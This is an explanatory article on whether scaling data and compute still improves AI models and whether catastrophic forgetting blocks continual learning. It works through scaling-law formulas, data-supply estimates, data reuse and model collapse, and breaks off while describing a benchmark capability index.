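# Whether More Data and Compute Still Make AI Proportionally More Capable, and Whether Catastrophic Forgetting Prevents Continual Learning

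## What do the two claims say?

Scaling, in artificial intelligence (AI), means improving a system by making it larger and training it on more data with more computing power. Catastrophic forgetting is a weakness of neural networks, the kind of program behind nearly all modern AI. A network that trains on something new can abruptly lose what it had learned before. Forecasts of AI often rely on two claims about scaling and forgetting. The first is that doubling data and computing power no longer doubles intelligence, so scaling can bring little further improvement. The second is that forgetting stops AI models from learning anything lasting after their release. Much planning depends on whether these claims are true. CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, points out in its textbook that if progress keeps coming mainly from scaling, people can forecast it better and prepare safety measures for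 the abilities they expect.

### How developers build and release a model

A large language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, consists mostly of weights, which are billions of numbers that hold what it has learned. Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model combines them with the weights through a long series of multiplications and additions to calculate a probability for every token that might come next. Before training, the weights are random, so the predictions are no better than random guesses.

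In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model predicts each next token in a very large body of text, and the training program then adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct token more likely. The model learns grammar, facts and skills this way, and they all end up spread across the same weights, which is why later training can make the model forget.

Researchers score the predictions with a number called the loss. The error on one token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. This is zero if the model was certain of the right token, about 0.7 if it gave that token a 50% chance, and about 2.3 if it gave it a 10% chance. The loss is the average of these errors over text the model has not seen, so lower is better. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) observes that the loss has remained a good measure of progress while many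 benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models, have become obsolete.

Compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train or run a model. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026) cites reports that OpenAI trained GPT-4, its leading model of 2023, on about 25,000 specialised chips running for about 100 days. At $10,000 each, the chips alone would cost $250 million. By one estimate, the run used about 50 million kilowatt-hours of electricity, roughly what 4,500 average American homes use in a year. To double the compute, a developer needs twice as many chips, twice as many days, or faster chips.

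After pretraining comes fine-tuning, which is further training on new material, such as good answers to users' questions. Developers also use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and the training program adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. Then they release the model, and in most cases its weights stop changing. The model can use a long document that a user pastes in, but this is in-context learning, which doesn't change the weights, so a new conversation starts from the same weights as the last one. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, the main reason developers keep the weights fixed is that adding new knowledge requires training the model again on the old and new material together, which is slow and expensive. A fixed model is also easier to vouch for, because customers use the same model that the developer tested.

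### Four meanings of "diminishing returns"

Taken literally, the claim about doubling is hard to assess because "twice as intelligent" has no agreed meaning. Twenty degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as ten, because the scale's zero is a convention, and the scales people use to rank AI models have the same defect. The economist Scott Sumner came close to making the literal claim on the blog Econlib in November 2024. He argued that someone who has fully absorbed ten well-chosen economics books and then reads a hundred more will not know ten times as much economics, and he doubted that they would know even twice as much. He expected something similar when language models are given more data.

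People who say that scaling brings diminishing returns may mean any of four things. They may mean it in the economist's sense, that each added unit of data or compute improves a model less than the unit before. They may also mean that scaling improves models less than past trends led researchers to expect, that models improve less per year than they used to, or that the gains no longer justify the money.

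These are very different. Suppose a company trains one model a year, spends ten times as much on each as on the last, and publishes a forecast of each model's score before training it.

| Year | Training cost | Forecast score | Actual score | Earnings from the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 million | 40 | 40 | $30 million |
| 2 | $100 million | 50 | 50 | $400 million |
| 3 | $1 billion | 60 | 60 | $6 billion |

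Ten more points cost an extra $90 million in the second year, or $9 million a point, and an extra $900 million in the third, or $90 million a point. Returns fell steeply, since each added dollar raised the score by a tenth as much as before. On this curve, doubling the budget adds only about three points (10 × log₁₀ 2), and doubling the first model's score from 40 to 80 would take ten thousand times its budget. Yet every forecast was right, the score rose by ten points every year, and earnings grew faster than costs.

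Changing one figure at a time makes the other complaints true. If the third model scores 54, returns have fallen below forecast. If the company needs four years to raise $10 billion for its next model, progress slows even though the relation between money and score has not changed. If customers find a score of 60 no more useful than a score of 50, the third model was a waste of money even though it performed as planned.

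This distinction came up in the comments on Sumner's post. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, who has long followed scaling research, replied that the returns had diminished "right from the start" and that developers had measured the decline in detail and designed their models around it. Sumner was right about the decline, but it was already known. A shortfall beyond the expected one would have been news, and there were rumours of that at the time. Bloomberg had just reported that an OpenAI model known internally as Orion had missed the company's targets, and that three leading companies were getting less from their costly new models.

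Gwern listed several possible explanations for such a report. The training run might have failed for technical reasons. The data centres might have been too small to provide the hundredfold increase in compute that had separated earlier generations of GPT, so that only a modest gain should have been expected. The model might predict text as well as planned but do no better on tests, or do better on tests but still not impress users. Only some of these explanations would count against scaling. A sceptical commentary in Fortune (2025) drew a conclusion more readily, taking remarks that November by the investor Marc Andreessen and others as the first signs that pure scaling might be hitting a wall.

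### Did anyone promise proportional returns?

*Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) describes the central finding of the research on which the industry built its plans. Loss falls predictably, along a power-law curve, as model size, data and compute grow. On such a curve, regular improvements require multiplying the resources by the same factor each time, so each improvement takes more resources than the one before. The research did not claim that capability grows in proportion to data and compute.

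The best-known statement from the industry's own side is just as plain. Sam Altman (2025), in *Three Observations*, wrote that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, and the resources he had in mind were chiefly training compute, data and inference compute, the compute a model spends while it answers. In symbols:

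*I = k · log R*

where *I* is intelligence, *R* is resources and *k* is a constant. Doubling *R* adds *k* · log 2 to *I*, and it adds that same amount whether the developer starts from a thousand units or from a million, although the doubling costs a thousand times more in the second case. To double *I*, one has to square *R*: from 100 units to 10,000, and then from 10,000 to 100 million. (The units here count from the level at which the formula puts intelligence at zero.) So the head of a company with a great deal riding on scaling described sharply diminishing returns in public, and presented them as good news.

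He could do so because he also observed that the social and economic value of linear gains in intelligence is "super-exponential". If value were only exponential, *V = e^(bI)*, then substituting the first formula, with natural logarithms, would give *V = R^(bk)*. If *bk* is greater than one, value grows faster than spending even though intelligence grows far more slowly. Super-exponential value would eventually exceed any such power of *R*. Altman therefore saw no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon.

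That conclusion depends entirely on the claim about value, and Altman offered no figures for it, though he did give one for the falling price of AI: the price per token dropped about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. His remark that one can apparently spend "arbitrary amounts of money" and keep getting predictable gains goes well past the range that anyone has tested. The newsletter AI Snake Oil objects to this kind of extrapolation. It grants that improvement with scale has been strikingly predictable, but argues that people misread what the research shows and that developers may already be near the limit of high-quality training data. It concludes that there is "virtually no chance that scaling alone will lead to AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can handle a wide range of problems at a human level).

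Informal remarks may well have raised higher expectations. Sumner remembered one or two people in the field telling him that more data alone would bring big gains. Gwern guessed that by "more" they meant something like ten times more, while an outsider would have pictured an extra 10 or 50 percent.

### The AI100 report

The most prominent recent statement that scaling is reaching its limits comes from the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a Stanford project in which a panel of experts assesses the field every five years. Its third report came out on November 10, 2026. Smith (2026), in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, lists the panel's twelve main findings. The first is that scaling powered the chief advances in generative AI of the past five years but "is running into data and compute constraints", which is shifting the frontier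 towards reasoning and inference compute. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*, gives two reasons: developers are running out of good unused data, and the compute behind the most advanced models has become too expensive. The panel expects the next gains to come from better algorithms, smaller models and letting models reason for longer.

These are limits on supply. A developer's failure to find twice as much good text does not show how much the extra text would have helped. The panel's complaint about cost is a judgement about value, and the panel also makes a broader one. It writes that "AI is not yet paying its way," since it finds no effect of AI in macroeconomic data or in companies' returns. This is in tension with Altman's optimism but does not refute it, because he was writing about what further gains will be worth and the panel about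 what investors have got back so far.

The panel disagrees with most people who talk of a wall about the pace of progress. Its last finding is that the past five years of progress were unprecedented in speed, and that if the pace holds, the next five should surprise us just as much. Stanford HAI (2026), the institute that houses AI100, likewise reports in its annual AI Index that capabilities are advancing quickly. Altman and the panel also disagree less than the headlines suggest. The panel treats the move to inference compute as a move away from scaling, but Altman counts inference compute among the resources inside the logarithm, so for him the same move is more scaling.

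### The second claim, and why people join it to the first

Continual learning means learning from a sequence of new experiences while keeping earlier knowledge and skills. People do this all the time. For example, a new employee picks up a firm's habits over some months without forgetting how to read. Training a model on something new can cause catastrophic forgetting, a sharp loss of earlier knowledge or skills, because the training changes the same weights that held them.

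Researchers agree that networks can forget in this way, but they disagree about whether forgetting prevents continual learning. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. In Sequoia Capital's podcast episode *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable", though he thinks today's models lack a great deal and that language models amount to about a quarter of intelligence.

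The two claims are logically separate, since scaling could stall while continual learning turned out to be easy, or the reverse. An argument about efficiency connects them. Language models need far more examples than people do to learn the same thing, and developers have compensated with enormous amounts of data. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel doubts that models have become much better in recent years at learning from few examples. He credits their gains mainly to more and better data and to the compute used to produce it. If the supply of such data runs short, the ability to learn on the job, as a person does, begins to look like what models lack.

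Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, makes the joint argument most directly. According to *AI Scaling Limits and the Research Paradigm*, a set of notes that draws on his interview with Patel, he holds that the age of scaling is over because there is only one internet to train on, and that progress now needs new algorithms, synthetic data (training material that AI models generate) and models that learn from deployment. Sutton and Javed reach a similar conclusion for a different reason, though they call synthetic data "a big mistake". They argue that the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that a model's approximations need constant updating. That would apply to a fixed model however well scaling had worked.

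The strength of the joint argument depends on which complaint about scaling it starts from. Diminishing returns in the economist's sense cannot show that an ingredient is missing, because developers have made all their progress so far under diminishing returns. A shortfall against forecasts, or a real slowdown, would be stronger evidence that one is.

The two claims may even be in tension. The essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?* argues that scale and pretraining reduce forgetting. Developers train a language model in several stages on very different material, from general text to reinforcement learning, and if each stage wiped out much of the one before, the procedure would fail. This is good evidence about training in which the developer chooses the data and its order. A model at work would not have that help, since, as Transformer notes, information in the world does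 not arrive in neat packages with clear boundaries. But if scale does reduce forgetting, a lab that gave up scaling to pursue continual learning would lose one of the things that makes continual learning easier.

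## How much does prediction improve when data and compute are doubled?

Doubling the data and compute behind a language model lowers its loss by a few percent. Researchers have known this since 2020 from experiments in which they train many small models, record the loss of each, and fit a formula to the results. A developer can use this formula, called a scaling law, to estimate the loss of a very expensive model before paying to train it.

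### The scaling laws of 2020

The best-known early experiments are those of Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. The team, at OpenAI and Johns Hopkins University, trained models with up to 1.5 billion weights on up to 23 billion tokens of web text. As long as the other resources were plentiful, loss followed a power law in each resource, meaning that it was proportional to the resource raised to a small negative power. For compute the law is

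*L ∝ C^(−0.05)*

where *L* is the loss and *C* is compute. The 0.05 is the scaling exponent. Doubling compute multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.05), or 0.966, a fall of 3.4%. Halving the loss takes 1/0.05 = 20 doublings, and twenty doublings multiply compute by about a million. Model size and data have slightly larger exponents.

| Resource | Scaling exponent | Fall in loss from one doubling | Increase that halves the loss |
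|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 0.050 | 3.4% | about 1,000,000 times |
| Model size | 0.076 | 5.1% | about 9,000 times |
| Data | 0.095 | 6.4% | about 1,500 times |

Returns diminish faster when a developer enlarges only the model or only the dataset than when both grow together. "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" estimates that a model eight times larger needs about five times as much data to keep a data shortage from hurting its performance. The paper reports no flattening at the upper end of its curves, but notes that they must flatten eventually, before the loss reaches zero.

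Kaplan and colleagues also calculated how to divide additional compute between a larger model and more training text. With ten times the compute, they advised making the model 5.5 times larger and using only 1.8 times as much text. Developers followed this advice. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and each trained on only about 300 billion tokens.

### The formula of 2022

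That division of the budget turned out to be a mistake. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models at DeepMind and concluded that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. They traced part of their disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights and which developers gradually lower during a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for every run, so losses measured partway through, before the learning rate had come down, were higher than a shorter run with its own schedule would have reached. This biased the results towards larger models over more text. To test their conclusion, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla with the same compute budget as Gopher, but made it a quarter of the size and used more than four times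 as much text. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests.

Their formula for the loss has three parts:

*L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β*

Here *N* is the number of weights (also called parameters) and *D* is the number of training tokens. The fitted constants are *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, *α* = 0.34 and *β* = 0.28. The size term, *A/N^α*, is the penalty for a model too small to hold all the patterns in text. The data term, *B/D^β*, is the penalty for training on too little text. Both terms shrink towards zero as *N* and *D* grow.

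*E* is the irreducible loss, which remains however large the model and its data become. Some loss always remains because text is partly unpredictable. Nobody can know for certain which name will follow "they called their daughter", for example. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) describes the loss as the entropy of the data (its inherent unpredictability) plus the gap between the true probabilities and the model's. *E* is an estimate of that entropy, and the size and data terms add up to the gap, or reducible loss.

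Training a model takes about six operations per weight for each token, so *C ≈ 6ND*, where *C* is the total number of operations, *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of training tokens. To predict a token, the model uses each weight in one multiplication and one addition. Calculating how to adjust the weights takes about twice as many operations, or four per weight.

### One doubling, worked through

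Chinchilla had 70 billion weights and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so training took about 6 × 10²³ operations. The formula gives it a size term of about 0.08, a data term of about 0.16 and a total loss of about 1.94. The table shows the effect of adding resources.

| Weights | Tokens | Compute | Reducible loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1× | 0.247 | 1.937 |
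| 70 billion | 2.8 trillion | 2× | 0.218 | 1.908 |
| 140 billion | 2.8 trillion | 4× | 0.200 | 1.890 |
| 280 billion | 5.6 trillion | 16× | 0.163 | 1.853 |
| 560 billion | 11.2 trillion | 64× | 0.132 | 1.822 |

Doubling both model size and data takes four times the compute and lowers the loss from 1.937 to 1.890. The total loss falls by only 2.4%, but the reducible part falls by about a fifth. The typical (geometric mean) probability that the model gives the correct next token rises from 14.4% to 15.1%, while a perfect predictor would reach about 18.5%. These figures don't measure what the larger model can do that the smaller one can't.

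The most literal reading of "doubling the data" is the table's row with twice the tokens and the same 70 billion weights. Compute also doubles, because the model processes twice as much text. The total loss falls by 1.5% and the reducible loss by 12%. Adding more text without adding weights would soon improve the loss very little, because the size term stays the same. Even with unlimited text, a model with 70 billion weights would still have a loss of about 1.77.

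In *Is More Data Worth the Cost?*, Wiegand, Hrycej and colleagues (2026) took a very small, stripped-down model with 2.4 million trainable weights and doubled its training set of news articles ten times. About 30% of the articles were enough to reach about 90% of the accuracy that the full set gave. The model's size was fixed, so the result shows how quickly a small model reaches its capacity and is a poor guide to what happens when model size and data grow together.

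The same formula gives a loss of about 1.993 for Gopher and 1.937 for Chinchilla, which used roughly the same compute. Splitting the compute better between model size and data therefore lowered the predicted loss by 0.057, more than the further 0.046 it would fall if Chinchilla's compute were quadrupled.

### How firm are the constants?

The worked example uses the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published, which were somewhat off. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points from the colours of a published graph and refitted the formula, obtaining *E* = 1.82, *A* = 482, *B* = 2085, *α* = 0.348 and *β* = 0.366. The DeepMind team's fitting program had stopped before it reached the best answer, and the team had rounded its constants too coarsely. The published uncertainty was so small that justifying it would have taken around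 600,000 training runs. The original constants implied that a model like Chinchilla should be trained on about 70 tokens per weight, although the team had used 20. The new fit gives about 20, which agrees with the team's two other methods.

The correction hardly changes the estimated effect of a doubling. Under the corrected constants, doubling Chinchilla's size and data lowers the loss from 1.974 to 1.940, and the reducible part falls by 22% instead of 19%. The correction has a larger effect on how much the loss can still fall, since it lowers Chinchilla's estimated reducible loss from 0.25 to 0.16. Researchers can't measure the irreducible loss directly, so they infer it from how the loss curve bends, and a modest change in the fit can shift the estimate by a large fraction of the remaining gap.

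Forecasts can also become less accurate far beyond the fitted range. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the Hoffmann formula to low-compute runs and used it to predict runs with up to 50 times as much compute. The formula matched the results well when fitted to all the data, but when fitted only to the low-compute runs, its predictions got worse as the gap in compute widened.

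### Are these returns poor?

The philosopher Toby Ord argued in January 2025 that the returns from scaling are extremely poor. He pointed out that scaling graphs look impressive partly because both axes are logarithmic, which turns a power law into a straight line. In the compute graph of Kaplan and colleagues, reducing the loss from 6 to 3 takes a million times more compute. If accuracy is defined as one divided by the loss, the compute needed grows as the twentieth power of accuracy. Computer scientists often call a problem tractable if the computation it requires grows as a fixed power of its size, but they seldom mean a power above three. In Ord's view, better algorithms don't solve this, because they reduce the compute needed for a given loss by some factor but don't change the exponent.

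Succi, Coveney and Hansen (2026), in *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents*, go further and call the situation unsustainable. With an exponent of 0.1, halving the loss takes 1,024 times the resources. Critics had objected that such exponents look small only because the older formulas leave out the irreducible loss. They agree that this matters but argue that it supports their case, because the irreducible part makes up more of the total loss as models grow, so each doubling removes a smaller percentage of that total. They add that the error of a sound numerical method should vanish as resources become infinite, but a language model's loss does not.

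In the worked example, when the model grows from 70 billion to 140 billion weights, total loss falls as if the exponent on compute were about 0.017, which is even worse than Kaplan's figure. Reducible loss falls as if the exponent were about 0.15. The exponent for reducible loss is the better measure of learning, because the irreducible loss is a property of the text and no model can lower it. Halving Chinchilla's total loss is therefore impossible, since the result would be below the irreducible loss. In the formula, the gap between the model's probabilities and the true ones shrinks toward zero as resources grow, which is what the physicists ask of a sound method.

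Ord's measure of accuracy is also one of several possible measures. When the loss falls from 6 to 3, accuracy doubles on his scale, but the typical probability of the correct token rises twentyfold, from 0.25% to 5%.

Even on the most favourable measure, though, Ord and the physicists are right that returns diminish steeply. Halving the reducible loss takes about 90 times the compute under the original constants and about 50 times under the corrected ones, assuming the best split between model size and data.

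Kaplan and colleagues reported that doubling the number of weights multiplies the loss by only 0.95, so the industry knew how small the gains would be when it began to scale and planned for them, as Gwern told Sumner. The shape of the curve therefore doesn't show that developers made a mistake. Ord largely accepts this. He suggests that people such as Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei were impressed because a big company could still afford a thousand times more compute than the largest existing experiment had used, and the results might be worth far more than they cost. He also agrees with Altman that value can grow quickly even where accuracy grows slowly.

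The disagreement is about how long developers can keep multiplying their budgets, which depends on costs and benefits as well as exponents. Succi and colleagues conclude that scaling is "unsustainable" from the exponents alone. They propose working on AI with a built-in understanding of physics. Ord also takes the low returns as a hint that better methods exist, since people become intelligent without reading the whole internet. If someone found a method with a larger exponent, companies could use it in the data centres they have built for the present one.

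### Why would loss follow a power law?

Researchers have not agreed on an explanation for scaling laws. The leading hypothesis, according to *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026), is that they reflect the statistical structure of the data as well as the learning method.

Some facts come up in text far more often than others. Suppose a model learns the most common facts first, and its remaining error is the total frequency of the facts it has not learned. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) describes a toy model that behaves this way under some conditions. If the frequency of the *i*th most common fact is proportional to 1/*i*², learning twice as many facts halves the error. If the frequency falls off much more slowly, as 1/*i*^1.1, halving the error requires learning 1,024 times as many. A long tail of rare facts is therefore enough to produce a power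 law with a very small exponent.

Succi and colleagues also estimate the exponent with a geometric argument from Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan. It assumes that the data vary in *d* independent ways and that the model divides this space into small cells, with a simple approximation in each. Halving the width of the cells takes 2^*d* times as many cells and cuts the error by a factor of about 16, or 2⁴, so the exponent is about 4/*d*. Succi and colleagues put *d* at around 100 for language models, which gives 0.04, close to Kaplan's figure for compute. Rougher data would make the exponent smaller.

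A third explanation concerns the model's width, which is the length of the list of numbers it uses to represent each token. Models represent many more features than this list has entries, so the features overlap and interfere with one another, which is called superposition. In the toy model, the interference is proportional to 1/width. Openly available language models fit this well, with a measured exponent of 0.91 compared with the predicted 1, but *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) warns that a matching exponent does not identify the mechanism. In *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*, Liu proposes a separate cause for the effect of depth, which is that a model's layers reduce error mainly by averaging, much as the average of several estimates tends to be more accurate than a single one.

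If the data determine the exponent, a better training method will reduce the compute needed to reach a given loss but won't change how steeply that compute rises as the loss falls. Choosing better data might change this. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* also cautions that the exponents aren't universal constants, and that the power-law form may be partly an artefact of how researchers fit their curves.

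### How much text is left?

These laws call for twice the tokens when compute grows fourfold, if it is split optimally between model size and training text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) reports that the compute developers use for pretraining grows about fourfold a year, while the text on the web grows by about 3%. Developers who follow these laws therefore need about twice as much text each year.

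The most careful estimate of the stock of public text written by people comes from the research group Epoch AI. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) puts it at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. This figure excludes text too poor to train on and allows for training on the rest several times. The group estimated an 80% chance that developers would be training on the whole stock by some point between 2026 and 2032.

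The date when the stock of text runs out depends heavily on how developers build their models. Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per weight gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training compute, but as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses, it ignores the cost of running the model afterwards. Small models are cheaper to run, so companies train them on far more text than the ratio calls for, in some cases 2,000 tokens per weight. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that if developers kept to the ratio, the stock would be enough for a model trained with 5 × 10²⁸ operations, which they expected in 2028. Using five times more text than the ratio calls for would bring the date forward to 2027, and a hundred times more would bring it forward to 2025.

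In 2022 the same group expected high-quality text to run out by 2024. They later raised their estimate of the stock because carefully filtered web pages proved at least as good as books and scientific papers, and because models could benefit from training on the same text more than once. The AI100 panel's statement that good unused data are running out fits the early part of the group's range. A commenter in the online discussion *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* is slightly less worried about the present and thinks text is "plausibly in some trouble" for models trained with 2026 compute and probably in a lot of trouble for those of 2028 to 2030.

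When the text runs out, developers can still improve prediction by enlarging the model. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that this could bring as much improvement as another hundredfold increase in compute with ample data, after which the gains would level off. Hoffmann's formula suggests they would level off at a loss of about 1.73, because with 300 trillion tokens the data term stays at about 0.04 however large the model is. That would remove about 85% of Chinchilla's reducible loss. But this estimate extrapolates to 600 times as much data as the formula was fitted on, which was at most 500 billion tokens.

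### Using the same text again

A developer who is short of text can train on it several times. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) trained about 400 models to measure how well this works. They trained one model with 8.7 billion weights on the same 44 billion tokens four times, and another of the same size once on 178 billion different tokens. The model trained on repeated text had a loss only 0.5% higher.

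They summed up the results in a formula for the effective amount of data:

*D′ = U × [1 + R\* × (1 − e^(−R/R\*))]*

*U* is the number of different tokens, *R* is the number of passes after the first, and *R\** is a fitted constant of about 15. Four passes over a text improve prediction as much as one pass over about 3.7 times as much new text. Sixteen passes are equivalent to 10.5 times as much, and further passes can't raise this above about 16 times.

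Later experiments show that repeating the same text too often in training can raise a model's loss on new text. The model begins to memorise the repeated text instead of learning patterns that carry over, which is called overfitting. The formula doesn't account for this, because it assumes that repetition eventually stops helping but never does harm. Kim and colleagues observed overfitting and noted that the 2023 team had left out most of its overfitted runs when fitting the formula.

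Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, therefore went back to Hoffmann's formula, counted repeated tokens as if they were new, and added a penalty for the repetition. In its simplest form the penalty is

*P × R × N/U*

where *P* is a fitted constant. The penalty grows with the number of extra passes and with the size of the model relative to its text. In the full version each further pass does more damage than the last, so beyond a certain budget it is better to enlarge the model and make fewer passes. Muennighoff and colleagues had advised the opposite, smaller models and more passes.

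The newer team tested both pieces of advice with 500 million tokens and a fixed amount of compute. They trained a model with 950 million weights for seven passes over the data, following the 2023 formula, and one with 2.2 billion weights for three passes, following their own. Their model had a perplexity of 17.7, compared with 19.3 for the other. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better. They also found that strong weight decay, a setting that pulls the weights towards zero during training and so discourages memorising, cut the penalty by about 70%.

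Kim and colleagues studied how much a model could improve with unlimited compute but only 200 million tokens of text. With standard settings, making more passes over the text or adding more weights eventually made the model worse. With weight decay up to 30 times the usual strength, larger models kept improving, towards a predicted loss of 3.43 for an infinitely large model (lower is better). Training several models separately and averaging their predictions did better, with a limit of 3.27 for models of 300 million weights, possibly because each model picks up different patterns in the same text. They estimated that combining all these methods improved predictions as much as training on 5.17 times more data.

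Running many models side by side takes a lot of compute, but the team trained a single model to imitate a group of eight and kept 83% of the benefit. The methods also worked on mathematical text, where using them to train on 4 billion tokens gave better results than ordinary training on 73 billion.

These large savings weaken the argument that a fixed stock of text means a fixed limit on ability. However, they come from datasets more than a million times smaller than Epoch AI's estimate of the stock, and the team's prediction that they will hold for larger datasets is an extrapolation. If the demand for text doubles every year, a fivefold saving postpones the shortage by a little over two years, and researchers would have to keep finding further savings to postpone it for longer.

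The best training plan also depends on the price of data. *Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant, 2026) proposes a formula that separates the number of different examples from the number of times a model sees them. When data are free, the best plan is the same as Chinchilla's, but as data become more expensive, it shifts towards smaller datasets and more passes over them. This applies to a developer who can still buy more text, so it doesn't contradict Lovelace and colleagues, who fixed the amount of text in advance.

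### Text that models write

Developers can also train models on synthetic data, but models trained on the output of other models may get steadily worse. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) named this process model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*.

When a model is trained on text generated by an earlier model, rare facts are the first to disappear. Suppose a fact appears on average once in every 10,000 sentences, and a model generates 10,000 sentences to train its successor. There is a 37% chance that none of them contains the fact, in which case the successor never learns it. Each generation loses a few more rare facts and regains none, so the output becomes less varied. In simple statistical models, all variety provably disappears in the end.

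The researchers also tested this on a small language model with 125 million weights, training each generation on text produced by the previous one. The predictions got worse, and later generations produced some text that the original model would never have written. The damage was minor when the researchers kept a random 10% of the original human text in each round of training.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, replied that the experiment rests on an unrealistic assumption. In most such studies, new synthetic text replaces the old data, whereas on the internet it accumulates alongside human text. They trained series of small language models on children's stories both ways. When each generation's output replaced the earlier data, the loss rose from one generation to the next. When the output accumulated alongside the original stories, the loss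 stayed level or fell. Keeping the original stories helped beyond simply providing more text, because models trained on equally large but purely synthetic collections still got worse, though more slowly.

The result has been proved for simple linear models. If synthetic data replace the old data, each generation of models adds the same amount of error, so the total grows without limit. If the data accumulate instead, the nth generation adds error proportional to 1/n², so the total stays below a fixed bound.

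Researchers still disagree about model collapse. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) reports that some find it even when real and synthetic data are mixed, and that others think accumulating data only delays it. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that even when training is stable, a model trained on a growing pile of synthetic text can do worse than one trained on the real data alone. A bound on the damage is good news for developers who collect text from a web full of AI writing, but it doesn't show that synthetic text can replace the human text they are short of.

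Still, the collapse experiments feed one model's output to the next without any selection, which a developer would have no reason to do on purpose. Carefully produced synthetic text can help. Kim and colleagues trained a model to imitate another of the same size and design, and the copy had a lower loss than the original. In mid-2024 Villalobos and colleagues judged that synthetic data had reliably improved models only in fairly narrow fields such as mathematics and programming. In those fields a program can often check answers, so a developer can train only on the answers that pass.

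## Does a small fall in prediction error mean a small gain in ability?

Doubling a model's resources reduces its loss by a few percent, which can mean a small gain in ability or a very large one. Loss is averaged over all tokens, so the last word of a cliché counts as much as a crucial step in a proof. The effect of a lower average loss on ability therefore depends on the task, and the gain can look larger or smaller depending on the scale researchers use to report it.

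The same improvement in capability raises a success rate by different amounts depending on where the rate starts. *How Much Has Embodied AI Progressed?* (2026), a comparison of programs that control robots, defines capability so that the odds of success are roughly a program's capability divided by the difficulty of the task. A program that succeeds half the time has odds of 1 to 1, and doubling its capability makes them 2 to 1, or 67%. A program that succeeds 90% of the time has odds of 9 to 1, and doubling its capability makes them 18 to 1, or 95%. The second program gains only 5 percentage points, compared with 17 for the first, but its failure rate nearly halves.

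### The MMLU-Pro curve

One pessimistic estimate comes from *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (Shukla, 2025), which fits a curve to models' accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a widely used test of knowledge and reasoning. Shukla concludes that each tenfold increase in training compute now adds only one or two percentage points. On the curve, a tenfold increase adds about 12 points at 10²⁵ operations, about 3 points at 10²⁶ and less than one beyond 10²⁷. Shukla infers that scale alone will not lead to artificial general intelligence.

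A score capped at 100% has to flatten, however good the models become, and Shukla's curve levels off near 95%. By Shukla's figures, raising the score from 90% to 95% takes 5.6 times the compute and halves the number of wrong answers, whereas halving the reducible loss takes about 90 times the compute under Hoffmann's formula. Someone who counted errors could read the same curve as evidence of rather good returns.

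The fit is fragile. Shukla anchored the curve on just two models, Llama 3 70B and Claude 4.1, and took its exponent, 0.34, from Hoffmann and colleagues. In their formula, 0.34 is the exponent for model size, while the exponent for compute is only about 0.15.

The graph also puts models from GPT-3 to Claude Opus 4 on one curve, although developers improved their data and training methods over that period. The curve therefore can't separate the effect of compute from the effect of these improvements. If the improvements produced part of the rise, compute produced less of it than the curve suggests, which would weaken the case for scaling.

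### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Once most models score above 90% on a test, it can no longer tell them apart, so researchers have looked for a scale that outlasts any single test. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built one from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Epoch AI publishes a continuously updated version as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The method assumes that

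*score = σ(α × (C − D))*

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, *α* is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker from stronger models, and *σ* is an S-shaped curve, *σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))*. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. A computer program searches for the values of *C*, *D* and *α* that best reproduce all the scores at once. Two models need not have taken the same tests, as long as other models link those tests together.

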